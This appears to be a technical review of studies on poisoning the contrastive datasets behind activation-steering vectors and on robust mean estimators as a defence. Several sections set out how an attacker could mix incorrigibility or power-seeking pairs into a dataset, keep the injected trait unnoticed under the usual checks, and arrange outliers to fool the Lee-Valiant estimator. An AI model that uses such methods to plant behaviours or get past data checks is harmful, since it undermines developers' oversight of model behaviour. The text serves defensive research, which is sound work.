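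*Genesis Steering* provides some evidence that a vector's direction limits how far α can be raised. It compares vectors computed from different selections of 128 examples, all scaled to the same length. One pair of vectors came from the examples ranked lowest and highest by Min-K%++, a score for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. At the highest strength tested, the vector from the lowest-ranked examples produced the target behaviour in 79% of cases, with no degenerate output. The vector from the highest-ranked examples produced it in 52%, with degenerate output in 48%. The comparison shows that the same increase in strength can have very different effects with two vectors of equal length, though it did not involve swapped labels.

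### How common label errors are

Anderson and colleagues describe mislabelling as common. They cite *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), which measured label errors in four datasets on factual consistency. Each example in these datasets is labelled for whether one text agrees with the facts in another.

Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each dataset and had four language models relabel them. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label. They found error rates between 6.2% and 21.2%. These rates are uncertain because the samples were small, and the estimated lower bounds for the full datasets range from 3.0% to 15.8%. The method could miss errors because it kept the original label whenever the models agreed with it.

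A more recent audit examined preference data, in which each record has one response that a person preferred and one that the person rejected, a form close to that of a contrastive pair. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) checked HH-RLHF, a large Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They showed a language model each record next to a similar one that seemed to contradict it, and asked which of the two, if either, had the wrong preference. In random samples, the model flagged 14.9% of training records and 18.4% of test records as wrong.

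These figures depend heavily on which model judges the records. When Song and colleagues gave the test records to two more models, any two of the three gave the same verdict in only 60% to 68% of cases. The first model had confirmed 191 errors in the test data, mostly by checking suspicious records, but all three agreed on only 38. No people checked the verdicts. Placing each record beside a contradictory one may also make a model more likely to report an error.

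The table compares these rates with the older crowdworker check by Perez and colleagues (2023). The last column shows the fraction of its length a steering vector would keep if the same proportion of its pairs were swapped at random.

| Dataset | Source | Error rate | Length left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written statements | Perez and colleagues | 4.5% | 0.91 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | Nahum and colleagues | 6.2% | 0.88 |
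| VitaminC (fact checking) | Nahum and colleagues | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| HH-RLHF, training records | Song and colleagues | 14.9% | 0.70 |
| MNBM (summaries) | Nahum and colleagues | 16.9% | 0.66 |
| HH-RLHF, test records | Song and colleagues | 18.4% | 0.63 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | Nahum and colleagues | 21.2% | 0.58 |

Only BEGIN has an error rate above 20%, the level at which steering began to weaken clearly. If steering datasets have similar error rates, ordinary labelling errors would therefore shorten most steering vectors without making them useless. That is a considerable assumption, because none of these audits measured a dataset built for steering, and pairs written to opposite instructions may be easier to label than summaries or dialogue.

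The overall error rate can also understate the damage when people label texts one at a time instead of in pairs. The fraction of the vector's length that remains is then 1 minus the share of wrong labels among texts labelled positive, minus the share among those labelled negative. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 1,000 texts are labelled positive, and 50 of those labels are wrong. Only 5% of the dataset's labels are wrong, but the vector loses half its length. This kind of imbalance does occur, as in MNBM, where about 11% of the examples are positive.

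The Anthropic evaluation questions, from which Anderson and colleagues took their behaviours, have problems that a single error rate does not capture. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* found that some questions appeared more than ten times, so one wrong label could be counted repeatedly. It also reports that the answer keys for the model-written power-seeking and wealth-seeking questions were entirely inverted. If the power-seeking key was still inverted when the researchers tested Claude 3 Haiku, the 88% rate of power-seeking answers they recorded would really be 12%, which is closer to the 25% on the human-written questions.

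An inverted key has the same effect as swapping every pair. The vector keeps its full length but points the wrong way, so a negative α would correct it completely. But if the test questions have the same inverted key, the steering will appear to work normally. Subtracting the vector to make the model less power-seeking would then make it more power-seeking, while the test scores appeared to improve.

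The judge scores in the corruption study offer some protection against this error, because the judge used a written description of each behaviour instead of the answer key. These scores correlated with the average scores. A developer can make the same check by reading a few steered responses.

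## Examples of another behaviour mixed into the dataset

Well-written examples of a different behaviour can both shorten the steering vector and change its direction, whereas random text and swapped labels shorten it but leave its direction almost unchanged. Anderson and colleagues use the term "coordinated corruption" for replacing part of the dataset with pairs that all represent one other behaviour. It had the strongest effect of the three kinds of corruption they tested, and it can give the model a second behaviour the developer did not intend.

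### Outliers that agree with each other

Suppose that 240 of the 800 pairs in a dataset on coordination with other AI systems come from a dataset on incorrigibility. In a typical pair from the incorrigibility dataset, the question is whether the model would accept a change to its goals, and the positive response is a refusal. The text makes sense and the label is right for incorrigibility, so a reviewer looking for nonsense or swapped answers would find nothing wrong. An attacker could have added these pairs, or a developer could have merged two files by mistake.

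The differences of incorrigibility pairs point in roughly the same direction, so averaging does not cancel them out as it does the differences of random pairs. By the contamination formula, the computed vector is 0.7 times the coordination vector plus 0.3 times the incorrigibility vector, so it points between the two.

Anderson and colleagues corrupted an incorrigibility dataset with power-seeking pairs and found that using about ten times as much data did not reduce the damage, as was also the case with swapped labels.

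At a fixed steering strength α, swapped pairs can weaken the intended behaviour more than coordinated corruption does. Increasing α restores most of the effect lost to swapping, but after coordinated corruption it also amplifies the part of the vector that represents the injected behaviour.

### Six behaviours, each corrupted with the other five

For each of their six behaviours, Anderson and colleagues injected pairs from each of the other five, which makes 30 combinations per model. They scored each corrupted vector separately on test questions for the intended behaviour and for the injected one. An effective attack should lower the first score and raise the second.

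The outcome depended on how similar the two behaviours were. The researchers measured this by the cosine similarity between the two clean steering vectors, written ρ below. If both vectors have length 1, the push toward a behaviour is the projection of the computed vector onto that behaviour's clean vector:

```
push toward the intended behaviour:  (1 − ε) + ερ  =  1 − ε(1 − ρ)
push toward the injected behaviour:  (1 − ε)ρ + ε  =  ρ + ε(1 − ρ)
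```

The intended behaviour loses ε(1 − ρ), and the injected behaviour gains the same amount. This amount is largest when the two behaviours are opposed and falls to zero as they become identical. The table applies the formulas at ε = 0.3 to five combinations for which the paper gives the cosine.

| Intended behaviour | Injected behaviour | Cosine | Push toward intended (clean: 1) | Push toward injected, clean vector | Push toward injected, corrupted vector |
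| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | Incorrigibility | −0.67 | 0.50 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| Incorrigibility | Power-seeking | −0.57 | 0.53 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Myopic reward | Power-seeking | −0.12 | 0.66 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Coordination | Power-seeking | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Power-seeking is the injected behaviour in three examples, with different results. Adding it to an incorrigibility dataset produces the largest increase in the vector's effect on power-seeking (0.47), but the corrupted vector still slightly discourages it. The corrupted coordination vector encourages power-seeking most strongly, but nearly all of that effect was present before the corruption. The vector changes from slightly discouraging power-seeking to encouraging it only in the myopic reward example, where the original behaviour has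 almost nothing to do with power-seeking. An attacker who wants to introduce a new behaviour might therefore do best with a dataset on an unrelated subject.

### Coordination corrupted with incorrigibility

In Llama, this combination had the effect an attacker would want. As the corruption rate increased, the coordination score fell and the incorrigibility score rose. The same happened when Anderson and colleagues corrupted incorrigibility data with power-seeking data.

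"Increased" here means relative to the clean coordination vector, which suppresses incorrigibility. In the idealised calculation, a corruption rate of 30% removes most of that suppression, but the vector makes the model more incorrigible than it would be without steering only at rates above 40%, the highest rate in the experiments.

A developer who tested the clean coordination vector, saw that it also made the model more corrigible, and relied on that increase has lost most of it. The loss matters little if the model was already corrigible enough without the vector.

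The crossing point changes if the vectors differ in length. If the incorrigibility vector is twice as long as the coordination vector, the push along incorrigibility turns positive at a corruption rate of 25%, and at 30% it is 0.13 times the coordination vector's length. So an attacker would look for examples with large activation differences.

Judge scores on free text for five combinations in Llama, including this one and myopic reward with power-seeking, loosely followed the average scores.

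### Coordination corrupted with power-seeking

When the two behaviours were similar, the changes were smaller and less consistent. In several cases the corrupted vector steered the intended behaviour better than the clean vector. Anderson and colleagues suggest that examples of a related concept may have helped the vector generalise.

The lengths of the vectors could be another reason. If the power-seeking vector is more than 1.25 times as long as the coordination vector, the mixture pushes harder toward coordination than the clean vector does. This would improve the score wherever the score was still rising with α at the chosen value. Scaling the vectors to a common length before testing them could separate the two explanations.

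Even in these cases, the injected behaviour clearly increased. The idealised gain for power-seeking is only 0.06, though a longer power-seeking vector would make it larger. A developer couldn't identify the corruption from the steered model's behaviour, because measuring power-seeking would show a strong side effect with or without the bad pairs. Because of the overlap, the robust estimator that the paper recommends also sometimes misclassifies the correct pairs as the outliers.

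### Models in which the injected behaviour did not increase

Most results for Mistral and OLMo resembled those for Llama. An exception in both models was the coordination dataset with incorrigibility examples mixed in, where the coordination score fell much as it had in Llama but the incorrigibility score did not rise.

Anderson and colleagues describe such discrepancies as rare and attribute them to differences in which steering vectors are feasible for each model. A simpler explanation is that the two larger models, Mistral and OLMo, were already so corrigible that steering could add little. Up to a corruption rate of 40%, the idealised vector still points towards corrigibility, but more weakly. If the clean vector had little effect on these models, weakening it would also have little effect.

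The paper does not test this. If it is right, the exception is little reassurance about the larger models, because injecting incorrigibility into a dataset on an unrelated behaviour should raise the score above the unsteered level. One test would be to take only the unrelated combinations in the grid and compare each score with those of both the unsteered model and the clean vector.

### Why the usual checks miss the injected behaviour

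Developers normally check that a new steering vector produces the intended behaviour and that the model still works, but a vector computed from data with coordinated corruption can pass both checks.

Anderson and colleagues found that corrupting up to about 20% of the dataset had very limited effects on the intended behaviour, and they warn that an inserted trait "may go unnoticed" as a result. In the idealised calculation, 20% corruption leaves 0.67 of the push toward the intended behaviour for coordination with incorrigibility, 0.78 for myopic reward with power-seeking, and 0.96 for coordination with power-seeking. The researchers could detect the one-third loss in the first pair because they had the clean vector for comparison. A developer has only the corrupted vector, which appears to work if the model coordinates more than it did without steering.

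Scores on TinyMMLU, the study's 100-question test of general ability, barely changed with corruption. The researchers conclude that even a corrupted vector does not push activations outside the range the model normally produces.

That is reassuring about the model's knowledge, but it is not evidence about its other behaviours. A question on anatomy or contract law gives the model no opportunity to seek power or resist correction. The test is also imprecise. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a drop of two or three points could easily be chance. Asking the same questions before and after steering reduces this noise.

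A broader set of tests helps only if at least one of them measures the injected behaviour. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assembled 15 measures for comparing steering methods. These cover the strength of the intended effect, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, jailbreaks, social bias, truthfulness, how well steering transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. None measures power-seeking or incorrigibility. The tests of data dependence vary the number and choice of examples a method receives, but all the examples are meant to be correct.

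Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew with steering strength. In one test on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, difference-of-means steering raised the score for the intended concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.26. Raising α to make up for a weakened vector therefore tends to increase side effects, even if nobody has injected anything into the dataset.

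Tests more closely related to a safety problem can also miss it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became much easier to jailbreak. The study's data were not deliberately corrupted, so the result is a warning about relying on these checks.

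### Measuring other behaviours before and after steering

The natural safeguard is to test other behaviours with and without the vector. For example, a developer who steers toward coordination can also run the multiple-choice questions for the other five behaviours in the grid, such as power-seeking and incorrigibility, and compare the average scores with those of the unsteered model. This takes little compute, because each question needs only a single pass through the model.

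In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering toward one behaviour affected 66 others in two Gemma 3 models and a Qwen model, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The behaviours include everyday conduct such as conciseness, empathy and checking one's work, along with some safety behaviours. They computed each steering vector as a difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

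For each vector, Ong and colleagues first found the range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate. They then steered at five strengths within that range and sampled four responses to each of 96 prompts. A separate model rated every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings against steering strength. The average slope measures the size of the side effect, and is positive if steering amplifies the other behaviour and negative if it suppresses it.

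Many behaviours never show up in responses to neutral text, so the prompts came from six sets, ranging from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. For the same reason, TinyMMLU does not work as a test for injected behaviours.

Side effects were common. Between 33% and 50% of the tested combinations showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. In a small control test, random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points. In the smallest model, the largest effect was a 1.09-point change in taking initiative, caused by steering toward clear explanations of policy.

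If a clean vector has two or three dozen side effects, a developer who finds one has no evidence that somebody has tampered with the data. Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one shows what the vector does, but not which of its effects come from bad pairs. To find that out, the developer needs a second vector, computed from pairs that someone has checked by hand. A side effect that appears only with the suspect vector is a reason to inspect the dataset. However, a vector computed from a small checked set is noisy, so small differences between the two vectors' effects mean little.

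The results also show that the idealised cosines are only a rough guide to what a model will do, even though a projection of −0.17 or 0.86 describes the vector accurately. Side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, whereas cosine similarity is symmetric. In the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among combinations with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity between the steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

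Measured effects can take the place of the cosines. Suppose that steering toward A lowers B by 0.2 points, that steering toward B raises B by 1 point, and that the effects are proportional to the strength. If 30% of the pairs for A really represent B, and the vectors have equal length, the estimated effect on B is:

```
0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.16
```

The second term is positive for any behaviour that can be steered, no matter how misleading the cosine is. Ong and colleagues found only small departures from straight lines, which supports using this estimate within the range of strengths they tested. The estimate would fail if a behaviour could not decrease any further, which may be the case for incorrigibility in Mistral and OLMo.

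### Forecasting side effects without steering

The full measurement took about 128,000 responses per model. Testing a single vector would take 1,920 responses, each rated on every behaviour. To decide where to look first, Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that uses only unsteered text.

The method has two parts, which they fitted on between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses per model. The first is a probe for each behaviour, a list of weights r that estimates the judge's rating from the activation at a later layer. The second is a linear map W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the layer where steering takes place. To forecast the effect of a steering vector v on a behaviour, one carries v forward with the map and takes the dot product with the behaviour's probe:

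```
forecast = (W v) · r
```

If the result is positive, steering should amplify the behaviour; if it is negative, steering should suppress it. The forecast for A's effect on B can differ from the forecast for B's effect on A, because the method uses a steering vector for the behaviour being steered and a probe for the behaviour it affects.

To test this, Ong and colleagues held out each behaviour in turn and considered only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. For the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

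Those figures are better than chance but not nearly good enough to replace testing. The top tenth contained only 18% to 23% of the side effects that were actually among the largest. Cosine similarity predicted the sign of the flagged effects nearly as well, at 66% to 75%, and the difference could be due to chance for each of the three models. One practical advantage of the forecast is that it needs only a probe for the behaviour that might be affected, not a steering vector. Language models produced the ratings behind these results. When one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two agreed closely enough to meet the researchers' preset standard on only four.

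Ong and colleagues did not test the method on corrupted data. They used ordinary pairs and had in mind a developer who causes a harmful side effect by accident. Because the forecast is linear, injecting a share ε of the pairs would change it to (1 − ε) times the forecast for the clean vector plus ε times the forecast for the injected one. At a corruption rate of 20%, the total would include only a fifth of the injected behaviour's forecast, which errors of the size they report could easily hide.

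The injected behaviour must also be on the list to be detected. Power-seeking and incorrigibility are not among the 67 listed behaviours, though a developer could add them by writing a rating guide and fitting a probe for each. An attacker who knows which behaviours a developer tests for can inject a different one, so a fixed public list protects better against accidents than against attacks.

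## Replacing the mean with a robust estimator

A developer can reduce the influence of bad pairs on a steering vector, without having to find them first, by replacing the ordinary mean with a robust mean estimator. Of the several that Anderson and colleagues tried, the Lee-Valiant estimator worked best. It removed much of the damage from random text, swapped labels and examples of an opposed behaviour, but it was unreliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one.

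A robust mean estimator takes N points in d-dimensional space. A fraction 1 − ε of them are inliers drawn from a distribution with mean μ, and the rest can lie anywhere. The estimator has to return a point close to μ without knowing which points are inliers. To compute a steering vector, the developer applies the estimator separately to the positive and negative activations, then subtracts the negative estimate from the positive one.

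A single distant outlier stands out and can be deleted. Anderson and Phillips, who also worked on the steering study, explain in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) that a tight cluster of outliers is harder to handle. Suppose the inliers are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In high dimensions, almost all of them lie at a distance of about √d from their mean, which is 64 when d is 4,096. Outliers clustered in one direction at that same distance are no farther out than the inliers, but if they make up 10% of the data, they move the mean by 6.4.

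### What the classical guarantee requires

Around 2016, two research groups published the first fast algorithms that handle such clusters. For Gaussian data, the better of their guarantees bounds the error at order ε√log(1/ε) in any dimension. At a corruption rate of 10%, this is about 0.15, up to a constant factor, compared with 6.4 for the ordinary mean.

The guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² points, because even the mean of N clean points has a sampling error of about √(d/N), which falls to ε only when N reaches d/ε². With d = 4,096, that is about 410,000 points at a corruption rate of 10% (ε = 0.1) and about 45,500 at 30%, up to a constant factor. The steering study had 800 pairs, which would give a sampling error of about 2.3 in this idealised case.

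Real activations may need fewer points than this. In general, the sampling error depends on the data's total variance, summed over all directions. If most of the variance lies in a few hundred directions, the mean is easier to estimate than it would be if the variance were spread evenly over all dimensions. But the classical results don't guarantee anything for a typical steering dataset, so researchers have to test whether the estimators help.

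Robust estimators can help with far less data than the theory requires. Anderson and Phillips generated 500 Gaussian points in 500 dimensions, with 10% outliers. The ordinary mean had an error of 2.47, while four robust methods had errors between 1.04 and 1.14. The mean of the 450 inliers would have an expected error of about 1.05, so these methods removed nearly all of the error caused by the outliers. The methods did almost as well with 200 points. Two of the four worked only after the researchers adapted them to small datasets.

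### The Lee-Valiant estimator

In *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (Lee and Valiant, 2022), the algorithm has three steps:

1. Set aside a share γ of the points and compute a rough centre κ from them with a method called median of means. This method splits the points into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages separately in each coordinate.
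2. Measure the distance of every point from κ and mark the t farthest points.
3. Return the estimate below, where the sum covers only the points that are neither marked nor in the share set aside.

```
estimate = κ + (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − κ)
```

Lee and Valiant designed their estimator for clean data with occasional extreme values, not for data that someone has corrupted. They proved that, if all points are independent samples from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimator's error is close to the smallest that any method can achieve.

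Their formula for t is (2000/γ⁵) log²(20/δ). Even with the most favourable settings they allow, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm would discard 3.7 million points, and the theorem would require about 28 billion points. They did not try to optimise these constants, so anyone using the method has to replace them.

Anderson and Phillips set γ to one half, used ten blocks for the median of means, and discarded a share τ of the points, where τ is the corruption rate the user expects. They also tested a simpler version that discards the same points and returns the ordinary average of the rest, without adding κ.

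The two versions can give quite different answers. If eight values on a line are at 1 and two are at −9, their mean is −1, which is 8 away from the outliers and 2 away from the inliers. With −1 as the rough centre, the estimator discards the two farthest values. Four of the eight inliers were set aside, and four remain.

```
original version:  −1 + (1/10) × 4 × (1 − (−1)) = −0.2
simple version:    average of the four remaining values = 1
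```

The original version treats every discarded or set-aside point as if it lay at κ, so it keeps much of the error in κ. At a corruption rate of 30%, 65% of the ordinary mean's error would remain even if the algorithm found every outlier. Anderson and Phillips found the simple version slightly better, though they compared the two on outliers hard to detect by distance. Developers who adopt the method should check which version their code uses.

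Both versions need a value for τ. By default, Anderson and Phillips set it to the true corruption rate. Anderson and colleagues followed those defaults, so their steering results probably show how the estimator performs when given the right rate. A developer would have to guess the rate, and would leave in some outliers if the guess were too low or discard good examples if it were too high.

### When distance reveals the outliers

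The estimator works only if outliers lie farther than inliers from the rough centre κ, but the outliers also shift κ. With 400 activations split into ten blocks of 40, a corruption rate of 30% puts about 12 outliers in each block, so every block average shifts by a similar amount and κ ends up close to the corrupted mean.

In the example on the line, this didn't matter at 20% corruption. At 40%, with six values at 1 and four at −9, the mean moves closer to the outliers, to −3. It is then 4 away from the inliers and 6 away from the outliers.

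| Outliers among ten values | Mean | Distance of inliers | Distance of outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | −3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | −4 | 5 | 5 |

Real activations also vary around their own means. Let D be the distance between the inliers' mean and the outliers' mean, s the typical distance of an inlier from its own mean, and r the same for an outlier. The average squared distances from the corrupted mean are then:

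```
inliers:     ε²D² + s²
outliers:    (1 − ε)²D² + r²
difference:  (1 − 2ε)D² + r² − s²
```

If the difference is positive, the outliers are farther away on average, and discarding the farthest points removes a disproportionate number of outliers. If it is negative, the estimator mostly discards inliers. The first term shrinks as the corruption rate rises, from 0.6D² at 20% to 0.2D² at 40%. The second term, r² − s², depends on which group is more spread out, not on which is correct.

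### Random text and swapped pairs

Random text did little damage in Llama, so the Lee-Valiant estimator had little to repair. Wherever random text did weaken steering in any of the three models, the estimator restored the score to that of the inlier vector at corruption rates of up to 30%. The formula suggests that this happened because D was large, since strings of random characters probably produce activations far from those of ordinary questions.

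The estimator clearly reduced the damage from swapped pairs at corruption rates up to 30% and helped less at 40%. Swapping barely changes the vector's direction, so the estimator helped mostly by restoring the vector's length. It looked slightly more effective when measured by percent steered than by average score.

Swapped pairs are harder to find than random text. In the positive set, the outliers are negative responses to the same kinds of questions, so D is only the length of the steering vector. The two groups also have about the same spread, so the outliers are only a little farther away on average, and differences between questions can easily hide this.

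The estimator can be useful even if it removes only some of the swapped pairs. Suppose 30% of the pairs are swapped and the simple version discards 30% of the activations, half of them from swapped pairs. The share of swapped activations then falls from 30% to 21%, and the length of the steering vector rises from 0.4 to 0.57 of the clean value. If 40% of the pairs are swapped and 40% of the activations are discarded, again half of them from swapped pairs, the length rises only from 0.2 to 0.33.

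Retuning the steering strength, α, restores more of the length lost to random swapping than a robust estimator does, but it requires test questions with mostly correct labels, while the estimator requires only a guess at the corruption rate. The estimator is also more useful when the corrupted pairs come from another behaviour, because a larger α cannot correct the vector's direction.

### Examples of another behaviour

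The estimator consistently reduced the effects of corruption in all three models when the injected behaviour opposed the intended one. The vector's geometry improved only partially for both opposed and unrelated behaviours.

A robust estimator can be useful even if it removes only some of the outliers. In the idealised calculation for a coordination dataset with 30% incorrigibility pairs, the corrupted vector has 0.50 of the clean push toward coordination, and its push along incorrigibility is −0.17 instead of −0.67. If the simple version discards 30% of the activations and two thirds of those are outliers, outliers make up 14% of what remains. The push toward coordination then rises to 0.76 and the push along incorrigibility becomes −0.43, so the vector regains about half of what it had lost on both behaviours.

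Results were inconsistent when the injected behaviour was similar to the target behaviour. When power-seeking pairs were mixed into the wealth-seeking dataset, the estimator produced a vector closer to the power-seeking direction than the ordinary mean of the corrupted data was. Anderson and colleagues found that the estimator had treated the correct activations as outliers and so gave more weight to the injected ones.

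The distance formula offers a likely reason. Questions about gaining power and questions about gaining wealth resemble each other, so D may be small, and the spread of each group then decides which points the estimator discards. Take ε = 0.3, with typical distances of 8 for the inliers and 7 for the outliers from their own means:

| Distance between the two means | Inliers to corrupted mean | Outliers to corrupted mean | Mostly discarded |
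| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (different behaviours) | 8.5 | 9.9 | Outliers |
| 3 (similar behaviours) | 8.1 | 7.3 | Inliers |

In the second row, the injected examples are slightly more uniform than the correct ones, so they are closer to the centre and the estimator keeps them.

The mistake does relatively little harm because wealth-seeking and power-seeking are so similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. If 30% of the pairs are outliers and the estimator discards only inliers, the outliers' share rises to 43%. The vector's cosine similarity to power-seeking then rises from 0.88 to 0.92, and its similarity to wealth-seeking falls from 0.98 to 0.96. The same mistake would be much more serious with an opposed behaviour, but the two groups are more likely to lie far apart in that case.

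However, the estimator works on the activations, and the similarity between two steering vectors doesn't determine how far apart their activations lie. Activations also reflect topic, wording and format, so opposed behaviours could be hard to separate if their questions read alike, while much longer questions in one dataset could make even similar behaviours easy to separate. Anderson and colleagues therefore also report a signal-to-noise ratio for each combination, which divides the distance between the two groups' means by a measure of their combined spread.

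### An attacker who knows the estimator

The injected pairs in these experiments came from ready-made datasets, and nobody selected them to evade a robust estimator. An attacker who knows that the developer discards distant points would choose examples that resemble each other and lie no farther from the center than the correct ones.

Anderson and Phillips tested this arrangement on artificial data, with a tight cluster of outliers at the same distance from the true mean as the inliers. With 500 dimensions and a corruption rate of 10%, the formula gives an average squared distance of 505 between the inliers and the corrupted mean, and 455 for the outliers, so the estimator should mostly discard inliers. The estimator did much worse than the best methods, and at high corruption rates it appeared to do worse than the ordinary mean.

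Average distances can't be the whole explanation, though. Anderson and Phillips made the inliers five times as spread out and moved the cluster outward in proportion. The estimator should have failed again according to the formula, but it nearly matched the mean of the inliers except at high corruption rates.

An attacker could also delete good examples instead of adding bad ones. When Anderson and Phillips removed the most extreme points in one direction, no estimator beat the ordinary mean. The Lee-Valiant estimator fell further behind as the share of missing points grew, because discarding examples that look wrong can't restore the missing ones. If an attacker replaced the pairs that show a behaviour most strongly, removing the replacements would still leave the steering vector too weak.

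### The cost on clean data

A developer who doesn't suspect corruption might still use a robust estimator as a precaution, so its effect on clean data matters. With 800 activations and τ at 0.1, the simple version uses 400 only to find the rough centre and discards about 40 of the others, which leaves about 360 for the final average. Its sampling error should therefore be larger than that of the mean of all 800.

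Anderson and Phillips found little loss of accuracy on clean Gaussian data with τ at 0.1. The error became significantly larger at higher settings of τ because the estimator then discards more good points. Assuming a corruption rate of 40% to be safe therefore increases the error if the data are clean.

The study also tested the estimators on clean data from language models. It used 400 sentences in which "field" means an area of land, and took the vector for that word from four older models, including BERT. It then left out one sentence at a time and measured how far its vector lay from the mean estimated from the others. The Lee-Valiant estimator did about as well as the ordinary mean. This is encouraging for steering, but the study did not test the behaviour of a steered model.

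When used for steering, a robust estimator could cause two other problems that this test could not detect. It could shorten the steering vector if the activations farthest from the centre are those that show the behaviour most strongly. It could also leave pairs unbalanced. If it keeps the positive activation for a question about quizzes but discards the negative one, the subject of the question no longer cancels out, and part of it remains in the vector.

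### Why other estimators did little

Anderson and colleagues also tested median of means on its own, coordinate-wise pruning, and quantum entropy scoring, using the coordination dataset with incorrigibility pairs mixed in. All three did consistently worse than the Lee-Valiant estimator, and most gave almost the same results as the ordinary mean of the corrupted data.

Median of means is robust to a few bad blocks, so it helps when the outliers are concentrated in a minority of them. If 10% of 800 well-mixed activations are outliers, a block of 80 contains about eight, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 4,600. The ten block averages are therefore similarly corrupted, and so is their median. The method may work better if a developer has joined two files without shuffling them, because the injected pairs then fall into neighbouring blocks. In the artificial tests by Anderson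 and Phillips, it did nearly as well as the best methods at moderate corruption rates, which is better than this calculation predicts for well-mixed data.

Coordinate-wise pruning handles each of an activation's d coordinates separately, sorting the values, removing a share τ from each end, and averaging the rest. This works perfectly on the line with eight values at 1 and two at −9. In 4,096 dimensions, however, a cluster at distance 64 may differ from the inliers by only about one standard deviation in each coordinate, so few of its values look extreme. An error of 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate then adds up to a total error of 6.4.

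Quantum entropy scoring looks for groups of outliers that lie in a similar direction from the mean. Such a group can shift the mean only by adding variance along that direction. The method computes the variance in every direction and gives high scores to points that lie far out along the directions with the most variance. It removes the points with the highest scores and repeats the process until the largest variance falls below a threshold.

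This threshold is hard to set when there are more dimensions than points. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the largest measured variance in a clean sample of 800 points in 4,096 dimensions will still be about 10.6 by chance. The original method uses a threshold of about 1.7 when τ is 0.1, so it would keep deleting good points. In the test with 500 points in 500 dimensions, its error was 20.8, more than eight times that of the ordinary mean.

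Anderson and Phillips corrected this by making the threshold depend on d and N:

```
threshold = (1 + √(d/N) + 10/√N)²
```

For 800 points in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 13. This stops the needless deletions, but outliers now have to add a lot of variance before the method deletes any points.

With this correction, quantum entropy scoring was the best method in most of the tests. With sentences about fields of study mixed into those about fields of land, it almost matched the mean of the correct sentences in all four models. Getting this result on real data also required stopping the method once it had removed more than twice the expected share of outliers. The Lee-Valiant estimator did nearly as well in three of the models, but less well on images of cats mixed with images of dogs and on lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

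The order was reversed in the steering experiments, where quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers at all. Anderson and colleagues believe that the inliers were not Gaussian enough and that having more dimensions than points made the problem worse. The "field" experiment had at most about two dimensions per point, while 800 activations with 4,096 dimensions have about five. Success on one kind of model data is therefore weak evidence that a method, including the Lee-Valiant estimator, will work on steering data.

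Speed matters less. The Lee-Valiant estimator computes little more than one distance per point. In the test with 500 points, quantum entropy scoring took less than a second and a method based on gradient descent took 82 seconds. The slowest method took about 20 minutes, which would be inconvenient for a developer comparing many layers.

### Averaging the pair differences

A developer can also subtract within each pair and then apply the robust estimator to the differences, which produces a different vector. Anderson and colleagues found that this variant gave no consistent improvement and usually removed less of the outliers' effect than estimating the two means separately, although they had thought it might be more stable.

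The subtraction may remove the information that the estimator needs to identify corrupted pairs. An incorrigibility question in a coordination dataset differs from the other questions in topic and wording, which shifts both of its activations away from the rest. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of that shift, so the estimator can identify the pair only from the difference between the two behaviours.

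By this reasoning, a robust estimator should work better on the differences when some pairs are swapped. Within the positive set, the distance between swapped and correct activations is the length of the steering vector, but the distance between the differences of swapped and correct pairs is twice that. Subtraction also removes much of the variation between questions that would otherwise hide the gap. The comparison described above used injected incorrigibility pairs, so a separate test on swapped labels would be worthwhile.

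### Ten times as much data

The theory requires far more than 800 pairs, so Anderson and colleagues also tried the Lee-Valiant estimator in their two experiments with 8,068 training examples, one with swapped labels and one with power-seeking pairs in incorrigibility data. The extra data had not reduced the damage from corruption, and the estimator still removed only part of that damage. They conclude that small datasets are not the only reason robust estimators fall short.

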